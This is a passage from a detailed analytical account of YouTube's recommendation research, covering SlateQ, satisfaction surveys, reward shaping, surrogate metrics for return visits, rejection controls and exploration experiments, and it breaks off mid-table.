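Ie and colleagues first tested SlateQ on simulated viewers, who chose from slates of three videos drawn from ten candidates. Each viewer began with 200 units of time. A video normally used 4 units, but good videos used less and bad ones more, so good videos made sessions longer. Viewers could see a video's topic before clicking but not its quality. Fourteen of the 20 topics were of low quality on average.

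In this simulation, a myopic recommender offers the topics people are most likely to click on. One that plans ahead can do better by offering good topics that are slightly less tempting. It can also gain by shifting viewers' interests toward the better topics, because those interests change with what they watch. The simulation is designed to reward planning, so it can show whether SlateQ finds such opportunities, but not how common they are on YouTube.

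In a second version, the viewers no longer followed the choice model that SlateQ assumes. They looked through the slate from the top, with less attention for each lower place. The average engagement per session, over 5,000 simulated viewers for each method, was:

| Recommender | Choice model correct | Choice model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random slates | 159.2 | 159.9 |
| Myopic, top-k slates | 166.3 | 163.6 |
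| SlateQ with SARSA, top-k slates | 168.4 | 166.8 |
| SlateQ with Q-learning, top-k slates | 168.4 | 166.5 |
| SlateQ with Q-learning, linear program | 174.6 | 167.6 |

With the correct choice model and top-k slates, SARSA achieved 1.3% more engagement than the myopic recommender (168.4 versus 166.3). Building the slates with the greedy method instead produced a larger gain, raising SARSA's engagement to 172.1, but did not change the myopic recommender's.

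With the wrong choice model, SlateQ still beat the myopic recommender, but its best version's gain over random slates fell from 9.7% to 4.8%. Ie and colleagues suggest that SARSA may cope better than Q-learning with a wrong model because it doesn't use the model to pick slates during training. That is plausible, but the evidence is a difference of 0.3 between two methods that had tied in the first version. The test was also fairly easy, because it changed how a video's position affected its chance of a click but left out the near-duplicates that cause the choice formula the most trouble.

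A separate simulation compared SlateQ with Q-learning that treated each slate as a single action. Random slates averaged 160.6, full-slate Q-learning 164.2 and SlateQ 170.7. The full-slate method had to learn values for 1,140 slates and took about six times as long to train. Its 2.2% gain over random slates was smaller than the myopic recommender's 4.5% gain in the first simulation. In principle, it should eventually find the best policy, so its weak result is due to slow learning.

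The shorter conference paper, *SLATEQ* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019), adds that simulated viewers clicked on 71% of SlateQ's slates and 57% of the full-slate method's. The full-slate method recommended slightly better videos, but viewers were less interested in them. The two papers attribute the score of 170.7 to different versions of SlateQ, one that built slates with the top-k method and one that used the greedy method.

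### Three weeks on the homepage

In a three-week live test, YouTube used SlateQ for the homepage recommendations of a small share of its users. It tested the simplest version, SARSA with top-k slates. The comparison group had the production ranker, which scored videos partly by their predicted immediate engagement. In the test group, an LTV estimate replaced that prediction, while the ranker's other predictions, such as clicks, stayed in the scoring formula. Both models had the same inputs and network structure.

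People may return to the homepage after an hour or after a week, so discounting by a fixed amount per visit would make little sense. The engineers discounted by elapsed time instead. If one visit happens at time $t_1$ and the next at $t_2$, the later reward counts for

$$\gamma^{(t_2 - t_1)/c}$$

of its full amount, where *c* sets the time scale. With γ at 0.9 and *c* at one day, a reward an hour later keeps 99.6% of its value and a reward a week later keeps 48%. A fixed discount per visit would reduce both to 90%.

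The engineers followed each viewer for at most *N* days, but Ie and colleagues don't disclose *N*, γ or *c*. The "long term" in this test could therefore be a couple of days or several weeks. The published pseudocode lists a discount rate among its parameters but omits it from the formula for the LTV estimate that the network learns to match.

Engagement time was higher with SlateQ throughout the three weeks, and the difference was statistically significant. Ie and colleagues show the daily gains in a chart but do not give an average. The chart's axis in the conference paper is marked from 0.2% to 1.2%, which suggests gains of around 1% or less. The top three places on the page accounted for about 95% of engagement, and videos near the top produced more long-term engagement with SlateQ than in the comparison group.

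This is better evidence for planning ahead than any of the published REINFORCE tests, because those used the same reward window in both groups. Here, the main difference between the groups was whether the ranker counted later engagement. But the size of the LTV estimates might instead explain the result. They are normally larger than estimates of immediate engagement, since they include that engagement and whatever follows. If the engineers left the rest of the scoring formula alone, engagement would have gained weight relative to the ranker's other goals, which could raise viewing time even if the predictions of later engagement were useless. Ie and colleagues don't say whether they adjusted for this.

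They also report no measurements from after the test ended.

### SlateQ and REINFORCE compared

The REINFORCE system learns a policy directly. It raises the probability of recommending a video when a good return follows, without estimating the video's value. SlateQ learns these values first and derives the slate from them. Chen and colleagues had avoided value-based methods because they can be unstable, but SlateQ had an easier task. It compared about a thousand candidates instead of millions, and it trained with SARSA, which, unlike Q-learning, does not search for the best action during training.

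The REINFORCE generator could only add videos to the pool the ranker chose from, while SlateQ changed the scores that determined which videos people saw and in what order. SlateQ therefore affected viewers more directly, though its test covered only the homepage.

As YouTube tested them, SlateQ's SARSA estimates and REINFORCE's single importance weight both assume that the existing recommender will make the later choices. Both methods would therefore undervalue the tennis lesson in the earlier example until they were retrained on new logs that recorded what it could lead to.

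### Later use at YouTube and elsewhere

Ie and colleagues do not say whether YouTube adopted SlateQ after the test, but by 2024 the company was using a ranking method that builds on it. *Learned Ranking Function* reports that YouTube launched this method first for the recommendations beside a playing video, then on the homepage and in Shorts, its feed of brief videos. The method replaced a hand-designed, automatically tuned formula. Like SlateQ, it assumes that future reward depends only on the video the viewer clicks, but its reward measures satisfaction with the videos watched.

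The engineers, led by Yi Wu and Daryl Chang, changed two other parts of SlateQ. They replaced the choice model with one in which viewers go down the page and, at each video, either click, move on or leave. They also stopped treating a viewer who leaves the page as worth nothing, because that person may come back to YouTube through search or the homepage. A video now gets credit only for its lift, the reward that follows a click minus the reward expected if the viewer leaves. If someone who leaves would go on to produce a value of 5 elsewhere on YouTube, video C in the example above has a lift of 4 instead of a value of 9. The ranker sorts videos by

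$$\frac{p_{\text{click}}}{p_{\text{click}} + p_{\text{leave}}} \times \text{lift}$$

In live tests, a first version without the new choice model raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21%, and adding the model raised it by another 0.66%. When the engineers set the value of leaving back to zero, the measure fell by 0.46% across YouTube, even though the part credited to the recommendations beside the video rose by 0.2%. If a ranker is credited with viewing that would have happened anyway, its own page's results can improve while the whole service gets worse.

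Google also released RecSim, the simulator from the SlateQ experiments, as free software. Ie, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *RecSim*, describe it as a platform on which researchers can set their own assumptions about viewers' interests, how those interests change and how people choose. Chen and colleagues had judged that nobody could simulate YouTube's viewers realistically, and Mladenov and Hsu (2019) wrote in the release announcement, also titled *RecSim*, that faithfully reproducing all of a user's behavior was not an explicit goal. They wanted researchers to be able to isolate one kind of behavior and test algorithms on it before trying them on real people.

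Other researchers adopted both tools. *FEBR* (2021) used RecSim's model of changing interests to test a recommender for a simulated video platform, partly because live experiments would have been too expensive. The open-source machine-learning library Ray included a version of SlateQ written and tested for RecSim. But *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023), a survey, describes the user models in RecSim and similar tools as overly simplistic. It makes the same criticism of RecSim NG, the successor that Mladenov and Hsu (2021) presented in *Flexible, Scalable, Differentiable Simulation of Recommender Systems with RecSim NG* to address the gap between simulations and real applications.

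## Satisfaction surveys as a training signal

SlateQ and the first REINFORCE system optimized for longer-term results than the 2016 ranker did, but both still learned from viewers' behavior. By the time Google published them, YouTube was also asking viewers what they thought of the videos and training models on the answers.

Accounts of when this began differ slightly. Bergen and Shaw (2019) report in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* that, according to a YouTube spokeswoman, the company changed the recommender in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction". According to the Reuters report in Arab News, the new feature dates to January 2017. The engineers may have built it in 2016 and launched it in 2017.

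Jim McFadden told Reuters that he got the idea for the surveys after watching some particularly good videos, including a commencement speech by the novelist David Foster Wallace. Nothing in YouTube's data recorded how much he had liked the speech. YouTube began surveying nearly 10% of its users. One version of the survey asked them to rate a video from the past week on a five-step scale, from "one of the best" to "one of the worst". The recommender then promoted videos that it predicted people would rate near the top. YouTube also gave less weight to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, because people use them for different purposes.

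By April 2019 YouTube had added two internal measures of success, according to people who spoke to Bergen and Shaw. One counted all the time people spent on the site, including reading and writing comments. The other, "quality watch time", was meant to identify videos that did something more constructive than keep people on their phones. YouTube had not yet decided how to calculate it, although the same people said that both measures already influenced search results, advertising and creators' pay.

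In 2021, Goodrow described a more definite measure on YouTube's blog called valued watch time, which is the time people spend on videos they rate four or five stars out of five. The survey also asks people who give a high or low rating to explain it. It is unclear whether this measure grew out of "quality watch time", because YouTube declined to discuss the earlier measure.

Suppose someone watches a 30-minute video that they would give three stars, a 20-minute video worth four and a 10-minute video worth five. Their watch time is 60 minutes and their valued watch time is 30. The three-star video adds nothing to valued watch time but isn't subtracted from it, and a four-star minute counts as much as a five-star minute. The measure still rises when people spend more time on videos they would rate highly.

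Few people answer surveys, so YouTube trains a model to predict the rating each viewer would have given. Its engineers test the model by comparing its predictions with real answers kept out of the training data. YouTube also continued to treat watch time itself as evidence of value. On a page archived in January 2022, it tells viewers that longer watch time "suggests that you will have found a video more valuable".

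### Separate predictions for watching and liking

The 2016 ranker had a single target, expected watch time. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes a later ranker for the recommendations beside a playing video. For each candidate video, it predicts measures of engagement, such as whether the viewer will click and how long they will watch, and measures of satisfaction, such as whether they will like or dismiss the video and how they will rate it.

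The ranker combines these predictions into one score by what Zhao and colleagues call weighted multiplication. They don't print the formula, but the usual form raises each prediction $p_k$ to a power $w_k$ and multiplies the results:

$$\text{score} = \prod_k p_k^{\,w_k}$$

Suppose the ranker expects a viewer to watch video A for 12 minutes and give it 3 stars, and to watch video B for 8 minutes and give it 4.5. With both weights at 1, the videos tie at 36. If the engineers double the weight on ratings, B wins by 162 to 108. If they halve it, A wins by about 21 to 17.

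Zhao and colleagues tuned the weights by hand for the best performance on both engagement and satisfaction. Because the two conflict here, the weights determine how much watch time to trade for a higher star rating. YouTube has not published them. Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, cites the ranker as evidence that YouTube continues to put engagement ahead of people's well-being. The ranker's design confirms that engagement was still a goal in 2019, but without the weights nobody outside YouTube can tell whether it took priority over satisfaction.

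Predicting such different behaviors with one network causes a technical problem. If the network's layers are common to all the predictions, training it to predict clicks can make it worse at predicting ratings. Zhao and colleagues therefore divided part of the network into several smaller ones, called experts, and let each prediction use its own mixture of them. For prediction *k*, the mixture is

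$$f^k(x) = \sum_i g^k_i(x)\, f_i(x)$$

where *x* describes the viewer and the video, $f_i(x)$ is the output of expert *i*, and the shares $g^k_i(x)$ add up to 1. The click prediction might take 70% of its input from one expert, and the rating prediction only 10%. In the trained model, the satisfaction predictions tended to rely on a small group of experts.

In live tests on YouTube, the researchers measured engagement by time spent on recommended videos and satisfaction by ratings in surveys. The changes are relative to a small network without experts:

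| Network | Multiplications per prediction | Engagement | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, no experts | 6.1 million | +0.10% | +1.89% |
| Four experts | 3.7 million (same as baseline) | +0.20% | +1.22% |
| Eight experts | 6.1 million | +0.45% | +3.07% |

Both measures improved together, so a better network can serve both goals. However, all the networks compared predicted both kinds of behavior, so the test does not show how much viewers gained from YouTube's decision to rank by satisfaction as well as engagement.

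The ranker also corrected for a bias in its training data. People click more on videos near the top of a list, partly because of their position. Zhao and colleagues added a small side network that learns how much the position and the device contribute to a click. If the main network gives a video a 5% chance of a click and the top position multiplies the odds by 2.7, the combined prediction is about 12%. Training compares this combined prediction with what viewers did, so the main network doesn't have to treat the effect of position as a sign of quality. When the ranker scores new candidates, it leaves the position out. The correction raised engagement by 0.24%, but the researchers didn't report a satisfaction result for it.

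### Predicted satisfaction in the REINFORCE reward

Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2021) brought survey answers into the REINFORCE candidate generator in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*. Reward shaping means changing the reward to steer what a policy learns. The researchers, who include Minmin Chen and Ed Chi, describe their setting only as a large commercial platform, but *Learned Ranking Function* cites their satisfaction metric as similar to the one YouTube optimizes.

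The researchers first checked whether viewing behavior could replace survey answers, using more than two million video views that people had rated. Videos with higher ratings had a higher median completion rate, the share of a video that the viewer watched. But ratings varied widely among views with the same completion rate, so a recommender that uses only completion rate misses much of what a survey would have recorded.

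YouTube doesn't survey users about every video, and only about 2% of surveys get a response, so roughly one engagement event in several thousand comes with a rating. Adding those ratings directly to the reward would have affected almost none of the training examples.

Christakopoulou and colleagues instead added a second output, or head, to the policy network and trained it to estimate the missing ratings. This imputation head uses the network's lists of numbers for the viewer and the video to predict the probability that the viewer would give the video four or five stars. They blocked its gradient from changing the shared parts of the network, as with the earlier head that estimated what the old recommenders would show. They also trained the policy on engagement alone until the new head's predictions were good enough to use.

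Most ratings in the data were high, so a model could have done well by predicting that everyone would be satisfied with everything. To prevent this, the engineers gave each low rating three to five times the weight of a high one, then adjusted the predictions to match the actual proportions of high and low ratings.

The researchers also tested which information best predicted satisfaction. A model given only the viewer's state did as well as one given only the video's identity, its creator and how long the person had watched. A model given both sets of information did better. So a good deal of the variation in ratings depends on who is answering and in what circumstances. Some people may just tend to give higher ratings.

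The new return multiplies the engagement return by the satisfaction term:

$$\tilde R_t = R^{e}_t \times \tilde R^{u}_t$$

In the version that worked best, the satisfaction term is the predicted probability if that probability is above 0.75, and zero if it is not. Taking minutes watched as the engagement part, which is a simplification because the real formula is secret, three videos would score as follows:

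| Minutes watched | Predicted chance of 4 or 5 stars | Engagement only | Plain multiplication | With the 0.75 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.70 | 20 | 14 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 20 | 16 | 16 |

The threshold removes the first video's reward, whereas multiplication alone would have ranked it above the second. Watch time still counts, and the third video ranks above the second because people watch it for twice as long, even though they are less likely to be satisfied with it.

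Above the threshold, satisfaction affects the reward much less than watch time does. Raising the chance of a high rating from 0.75 to 1 increases the reward by only a third, while people can easily watch one video ten times as long as another. In Goodrow's bow-tie example, suppose the chance of a high rating is 0.99 for the one-minute tutorial and 0.76 for the comic video, which people watch for seven minutes. The tutorial's reward would be 0.99 and the comic video's would be 5.3. Survey answers would change the order only if the comic video fell below the threshold.

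A zero is also not a penalty. A video that leaves people miserable gets the same zero as a video they ignored.

The threshold also affects viewers unequally. If someone rates almost everything highly, nearly all their predictions will be close to 1, and their reward will again depend mostly on engagement. The policy will learn little from viewers who rarely give high ratings, because few of their views will pass 0.75. The researchers don't report how many viewers fell into either group.

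### A month-long live test

Christakopoulou and colleagues ran their live test for more than a month on a fixed, randomly assigned set of users. The comparison group had a REINFORCE generator that learned from engagement alone. Compared with that group, the new reward produced these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Satisfied engagement | +0.23% |
| Unsatisfying engagement | −0.93% |
| Five-star survey answers | +0.48% |
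| One- and two-star survey answers | −1.89% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissals of recommended videos | −3.03% |

The first two measures are partly predictions. So few people answer surveys that the researchers used a model to estimate how satisfied viewers were with everything they watched, then combined its estimates with engagement. They call these estimates "ground truth", which is too strong a term. This model had different inputs and a different design from the imputation head, but both predict survey answers, so both could reproduce the same faults in the surveys.

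The choice of measuring model seems to have mattered. In live tests, training the imputation head to predict whether a viewer would be satisfied worked better than training it to predict the number of stars. The researchers guessed that the first method did better because it was closer to how they had trained the measuring model. If so, part of the improvement came from making the imputation head resemble the measuring model.

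The actual survey answers and button presses are stronger evidence because they come directly from viewers. Likes rose and dismissals fell, although the imputation head used neither as an input or a target. The changes are small in absolute terms. If 5,000 of every 10,000 survey answers had given five stars and 1,000 had given one or two, the new reward would have raised the first number to 5,024 and lowered the second to 981.

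Plain multiplication reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfied engagement, so the gain in satisfied engagement depended on the threshold. The new generator nominated more videos that the measuring model scored at 0.9 or above, and fewer with lower scores. A separate ranker decided which of the generator's nominations people saw.

This is better evidence about satisfaction than anything in the 2019 REINFORCE paper, which reported only viewing. But Christakopoulou and colleagues do not report total watch time, so readers cannot tell whether the better videos came with less viewing or more.

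### Satisfaction as the stated goal

By 2024 satisfaction had become the main reward in YouTube's ranking. *Learned Ranking Function* defines that reward as "user satisfaction on watches" and treats other goals, which it doesn't name, as constraints. The system adjusts the weights on these goals automatically. One change to the model's design shifted a secondary goal by 13.15% with fixed weights, but by only 1.46% with automatic weights. Engineers still choose how strict the constraints are, using live experiments, so the system relies on human judgment as Zhao and colleagues' did, but in a different part.

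In 2025 YouTube's Todd Beaupré said the company wanted to know not only what viewers do but also how they "feel about the time they're spending", according to Search Engine Journal's *How YouTube’s Recommendation System Works In 2025* (2025). He listed likes, dislikes and survey responses as signals of how viewers feel.

At the Los Angeles trial in February 2026, Goodrow testified that YouTube's purpose was to provide quality entertainment and that the company had not designed it to be addictive, according to ABA Journal's *On witness stand, YouTube VP says his kids watch*. The plaintiff's lawyer produced internal documents in which the company discussed addictive features. According to The Star, he also told jurors that Goodrow's pay rose with the company's share price, which gave Goodrow a personal interest in engagement.

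Goodrow's statement at the trial that YouTube is not designed to maximize time partly fits the published research. A system that gives no reward for 20 minutes of a mediocre video is not simply maximizing time. But in the one reward formula that Google's researchers have described in detail, the reward for a well-liked video is higher when the user watches for longer.

### Who answers the surveys

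Most recorded ratings are high. Christakopoulou and colleagues suggest that people tend to respond when a survey asks about something they found highly satisfying. Suppose viewers are satisfied with half of what they watch, and 3% of satisfied viewers respond but only 1% of the others. Three-quarters of the answers will then be positive. A model that matches those answers will predict a 0.75 chance of satisfaction for videos that satisfy only half of their viewers, so those videos would pass a threshold of 0.75.

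YouTube tests its predictions on survey answers it has held back, but those answers also come from people who chose to respond, so a model could predict them perfectly and still be wrong about everyone else. To check for this, YouTube would have to persuade a random group of viewers to answer nearly every survey, perhaps by paying them. None of these accounts describes such a check.

Fans and opponents can also distort the results. Loyal viewers tend to like a star's videos and rate them highly whatever they contain. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher who studies YouTube, told Bergen and Shaw that the five latest videos from Red Ice TV, a channel whose critics accuse it of promoting white supremacy, had over 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Conversely, a large number of viewers disliked YouTube's own review of 2018 to protest against the company's treatment of creators. Such a campaign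 should be harder to organize through surveys than through a public button, because YouTube surveys a sample of viewers about videos they have watched, but sampling does not correct for an audience that sincerely likes extreme material.

Sincere survey answers can also promote false videos, and YouTube's executives accepted this from the start. If a viewer said that a video calling the moon landing a hoax was among the best of the week, the system would recommend it and similar videos more widely. Goodrow told Reuters that he would love it if the satisfaction signal pushed such videos down, "but people will report satisfaction on quite a variety of things". Chaslot said that users are not asking YouTube to optimize for truth.

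Goodrow repeated the concession in 2021, using flat-earth videos as the example. He also wrote that surveys show borderline content satisfies only a very small portion of viewers. Both statements can be true, because a video that most people would hate may reach mainly the few who enjoy it. A recommender that predicts each person's rating separately will then count those recommendations as successes. YouTube addresses this with separate models, trained on human reviewers' judgments, that can overrule the satisfaction signal.

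### Rating one video at a time

A survey covers a single video the person watched recently. This is a sensible way to learn whether a tennis lesson was clear, but the viewer may not know for weeks whether it improved their serve. An early rating also won't reflect the harm if a convincing medical video turns out to be wrong.

Ratings of single videos also don't measure how satisfied someone is with a whole evening of watching. A viewer can give four stars to each of fifteen videos and still wish they had stopped watching after the third, but valued watch time would include the time spent on all fifteen.

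Economists call what people choose their revealed preference and what they say they want their stated preference. Watch time relies on revealed preference, which is misleading when people choose on impulse. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model a viewer who can keep watching on impulse when, on reflection, they would have stopped. Even a platform that aims only to improve its users' welfare can then make them worse off if it learns what they want from engagement alone. In their model, engagement can rise because the content has improved or only because it has become harder to stop watching.

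Surveys let a recommender take account of viewers' considered judgments, but stated preferences can also mislead. People may give a documentary five stars because they feel they ought to, then never choose another. Multiplying engagement by predicted satisfaction guards against this error and against promoting videos that people watch but don't value, since a video must both hold attention and get good ratings. It helps less with videos that people would value but don't click on, because surveys cover only what they have watched. A viewer who wants to learn a language but keeps choosing football highlights can't express that wish in a survey about the highlights.

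### Buttons for rejecting videos

An undated YouTube leaflet lists surveys among the ways viewers can control their recommendations, but viewers can't request a survey. The buttons for rejecting a recommendation are always available. Two studies of how well these buttons work got very different results.

For Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, 22,722 volunteers shared data on about 568 million recommended videos. Software in their browsers added a "Stop Recommending" button to each recommendation. When someone clicked it, the software pressed one of YouTube's own controls, chosen at random for that person. Mozilla then counted how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected one afterward. It used research assistants and a machine-learning model to identify similar videos.

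Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used simulated viewers instead. In August 2022 they ran 140 automated accounts, and all but one completed the test. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, criticism of religion, the political left or the political right. This raised the topic's share of the homepage from between 2% and 11% to between 20% and 37%. Most of the accounts then used one method 40 times to try to get rid of the topic. The two studies found:

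| Control | Cut in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) | Unwanted recommendations prevented (Mozilla) |
|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 88% | 11% |
| Remove from watch history | 77% | 29% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 49% | 43% |
| Dislike a video already watched | 45% | 12% (any dislike) |

"Not interested" came out best in Liu and colleagues' study and worst in Mozilla's, and the difference in method probably explains much of this. Liu and colleagues' simulated viewers pressed the button up to 40 times on videos about one topic and watched nothing else in the meantime. Mozilla's volunteers rejected any videos they chose and may have kept watching similar ones, which would have signaled interest in them. Mozilla's result is closer to what an ordinary person can expect from an occasional click, while Liu and colleagues show how the system responds to someone unusually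 persistent. Liu and colleagues' percentages are also rough, because only five accounts tested each method on each topic, and each account supplied ten homepage recommendations at each stage.

YouTube replied to Mozilla that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers, 9to5Google reported. A spokesperson added that the report ignored how YouTube's systems work. The first point is partly persuasive, because someone who rejects one video about a football club may dislike the presenter, not the club. Mozilla would still count another video about the club as a failure if it judged the two similar. But in a test by Liu and colleagues, "Not interested" removed alt-right videos from the homepage entirely and cut videos from the political right from 26% of recommendations to 2%. Repeated clicks on it can therefore come close to filtering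 out a topic, which makes YouTube's reply less convincing.

None of the methods significantly reduced the unwanted topic among the recommendations beside a playing video. Liu and colleagues always measured them with the same video open, which was itself on that topic. These recommendations depend heavily on the current video, so having it open was in effect a request for more videos on the topic.

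Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube. After weighting the answers to match the age and sex of YouTube's adult audience in the United States, they estimated that 44% did not know the "Not interested" button existed. Of those who knew about it and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it. 35% knew about "Don't recommend channel", and those who had used it rated its effectiveness 4.1 out of 5, the highest score of any control.

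These figures also matter for the use of dismissals as a training signal. Zhao and colleagues' ranker learns to predict dismissals, and Christakopoulou and colleagues count a 3% fall in dismissals as a sign of greater satisfaction. If nearly half the audience doesn't know how to dismiss a video, many people who are unhappy with a recommendation will scroll past it, and the REINFORCE system's summary of the viewer leaves out ignored recommendations.

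## Return visits and exploration: stretching the horizon to months

People can rate a video within days of watching it, but it takes months to see whether a recommender keeps them coming back. In 2021 and 2022, researchers from the REINFORCE team began to treat more frequent visits as a sign of a better long-term experience. In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022) wanted to train the REINFORCE recommender to increase how often users visited, but found that they could not reward visit frequency directly.

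A study of 2 million people who seldom visited the platform found that only about 2.3% had become frequent visitors after five months. In a ten-month analysis, the median time to make that change was 14 weeks. Some people switched in under a month, while others went back and forth for much longer.

An outcome this rare is a poor measure of any one of the many recommendations a person sees in five months. Suppose a single video raised the chance of becoming a frequent visitor from 2.30% to 2.31%. An experiment would need about 18 million people who saw the video and 18 million who didn't for that difference to reach twice its standard error. The result would also come months late for a system that retrains continually.

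Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe two further problems at Spotify. If someone still listens to a podcast after 60 days, the credit might belong to the recommendation that introduced it or to later reminders. Separate teams also run the homepage, search and playlists, so no single team controls the outcome.

### Earlier signs of a later return

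A surrogate is an earlier outcome that stands in for the one that matters, as blood pressure does for heart attacks in some drug trials. Wang, Sharma and colleagues examined five kinds of behavior: the variety of topics people watched, how often they rewatched videos, how much of each video they watched, how often they returned to the same topics, and how soon they came back to particular pages.

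People who became frequent visitors watched a wider range of topics over time, but they also concentrated more on a few favorites. The share of topics they watched repeatedly rose from 15.3% to 46.9%. Some of this increase is automatic, because someone who watches 50 videos has more chances to repeat a topic than someone who watches five.

To find behavior that came before the change, the researchers trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on four weeks of early viewing. Given one person who would become a frequent visitor and one who would not, the model scored the first higher 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among people who had started out watching similar numbers of videos, it did so only 57% to 63% of the time.

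Two predictors stood out across these groups. One was the time between visits to the homepage, which is close to being an early measurement of the outcome itself. The other was the entropy of the topics watched:

$$D = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of a person's viewing that went to topic *i*. Entropy is 0 for someone who watches only tennis, 0.69 for an even split between two topics and 1.61 for an even split among five.

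The researchers then multiplied the REINFORCE return by a factor that depends on how the latest video changes the entropy of two weeks of viewing:

$$R_t = R^{o}_t \times e^{\,5\,(D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}})}$$

Suppose someone has watched 15 tennis videos and 5 jazz videos, and each video has one topic. The formula multiplies the return for a first cooking video by 2.28, for another jazz video by 1.20, and for another tennis video by 0.93. Ten minutes of cooking videos would then count about as much as 24 minutes of tennis videos.

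A second version rewarded videos when viewers soon came back to the homepage. If the viewer came back within a set time and watched something there for long enough, or watched a large enough share of it, this version multiplied the earlier video's return by 11. The researchers don't disclose the time limit. People who visit several times a day will often meet such a limit whatever they watch, so part of this reward reflects the viewer rather than the video's effect.

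In live tests against the existing REINFORCE recommender, the variety reward raised a measure of overall enjoyment and a proxy for long-term visiting, and both gains grew during the test. The homepage reward increased the number of satisfying views. It also increased visits, mainly among people who had visited rarely. The researchers show these results in charts without stating the size of the gains. The first test also used a proxy for visiting, so it does not directly confirm an effect five months later.

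### When a surrogate can mislead

A surrogate is reliable for judging a change only if the change affects the long-term outcome entirely through the surrogate. A drug that lowers blood pressure but damages the heart in another way violates this condition. A recommender that broadened people's viewing but made the service more tiring to use would also violate it.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, checked how well surrogates work at Netflix. They used the first 14 days of test data to predict the 63-day results for 1,098 versions of the service's personalization algorithms. The predictions led to the same statistical conclusion as the actual 63-day results about 95% of the time. But always predicting "no significant effect" would have been right 79% of the time.

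Of the versions that would have been launched based on the 14-day prediction, 79% had a significant benefit at 63 days. These launches would have included 65% of all the versions with such a benefit and none that proved significantly harmful. Zhang and colleagues argue that running more short tests would probably make up for the missed successes.

Netflix had an easier task because it predicted an outcome from earlier measurements of the same outcome. It also used its surrogate to judge changes, whereas Wang, Sharma and colleagues trained a recommender to increase theirs. Training can break the relationship between a surrogate and the long-term outcome. For example, people in the logs may watch many topics because they already enjoy the service, but a recommender rewarded for variety can produce the same pattern by recommending topics they try but soon drop.

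A more specific weakness of the entropy reward is that it can work against one of the patterns in the logs. People who became frequent visitors explored more topics but divided their time among them less evenly. Entropy rises when someone adds a topic, but it also rises when they spread their viewing more evenly over the topics they already watch. In the example above, the extra jazz video earns a bonus for moving the viewer away from a favorite.

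Wang, Sharma and colleagues say that a predictor is more likely to be a cause if it stays important across different samples of users. But a predictor can also stay important because it shares a cause with the outcome, such as users having more free time. Their live tests are stronger evidence because they randomly assigned the change in reward and measured more than the surrogate.

Visiting more often is itself a proxy for a better experience. People also return out of habit, or because a video stopped just before the ending. The increase in satisfying views makes it less likely that compulsion alone explains the extra visits, but none of the published measures comes from asking people whether they wanted to visit more.

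### Finding new interests for the viewer

The 2019 REINFORCE paper treated exploration as a way to collect better training data. *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) examined whether exploration could also help viewers directly by uncovering interests the recommender did not know about.

Researchers tried three changes to the REINFORCE system. The first added a bonus for spreading the policy's probability over more videos. The second multiplied the return when a viewer engaged with a video on a new topic. The third kept that multiplier and added a marker to the viewer's history wherever a new topic had succeeded, so the system could follow up on that topic.

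The researchers first compared these methods on logged data. In the table, accuracy measures how well the system identified videos that people went on to watch. Diversity is the average share of pairs of recommended videos that come from different topics. Serendipity is the share of recommendations that are successful and on topics new to the viewer.

| Method | Accuracy | Topic diversity | Topic serendipity |
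|---|---|---|---|
| Existing REINFORCE system | 0.070 | 0.784 | 0.037 |
| Bonus for spreading probability (medium strength) | 0.053 | 0.861 | 0.033 |
| Extra reward for new topics | 0.063 | 0.860 | 0.044 |
| Extra reward plus history marker | 0.063 | 0.859 | 0.046 |

All three changes produced similarly diverse recommendations, but their effects on viewers differed. In live tests, the bonus for spreading probability did not significantly improve overall enjoyment, and results were slightly worse at the strength shown here. The reward for new topics, with a multiplier of 4, raised enjoyment significantly, and the gain grew over six weeks. Adding the marker raised enjoyment further in a two-week test.

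Variety alone was therefore not enough. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that serendipity explains the difference. This fits the results, although the bonus for spreading probability also reduced accuracy more. When they rewarded videos from new creators instead of new topics, enjoyment did not change.

In the live test, a topic counted as new if the viewer had not engaged with it for seven days. Under that definition, 19% of events in the training data earned the extra reward, compared with 12% under a one-year window. More than a third of the supposedly new interests were therefore topics the viewer had engaged with in the past year, so some of the benefit may have come from reminding people of old interests.

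The history marker also led people to return on more days. More "casual" users, who had been active on 1 to 4 of the previous 14 days, moved into the most active group. The researchers use this shift as an indicator of long-term experience, but a two-week test contains only one 14-day period, so it cannot show whether the new habit lasted.

### Finding new videos for everyone

Exploration can also help unknown videos find an audience, but an ordinary A/B test doesn't measure most of this benefit. If viewers in the test group discover a good new video, the recommender learns about it and can show it to the comparison group too, so both groups benefit. Only the test group has the drawback of seeing less certain recommendations.

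Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, avoided this by dividing the videos as well as the viewers, so that each group of viewers could see only its own share of the catalogue. They kept the shares in proportion, for example 5% of viewers exploring 5% of the videos, because a small group exploring the whole catalogue would hardly affect any one video.

The test group had places reserved for recent or little-watched videos. Once a video had received a set number of positive responses, it lost this help and had to compete normally. The researchers then counted how many videos succeeded on their own:

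| Positive responses after the help ended | Period | Increase in number of videos |
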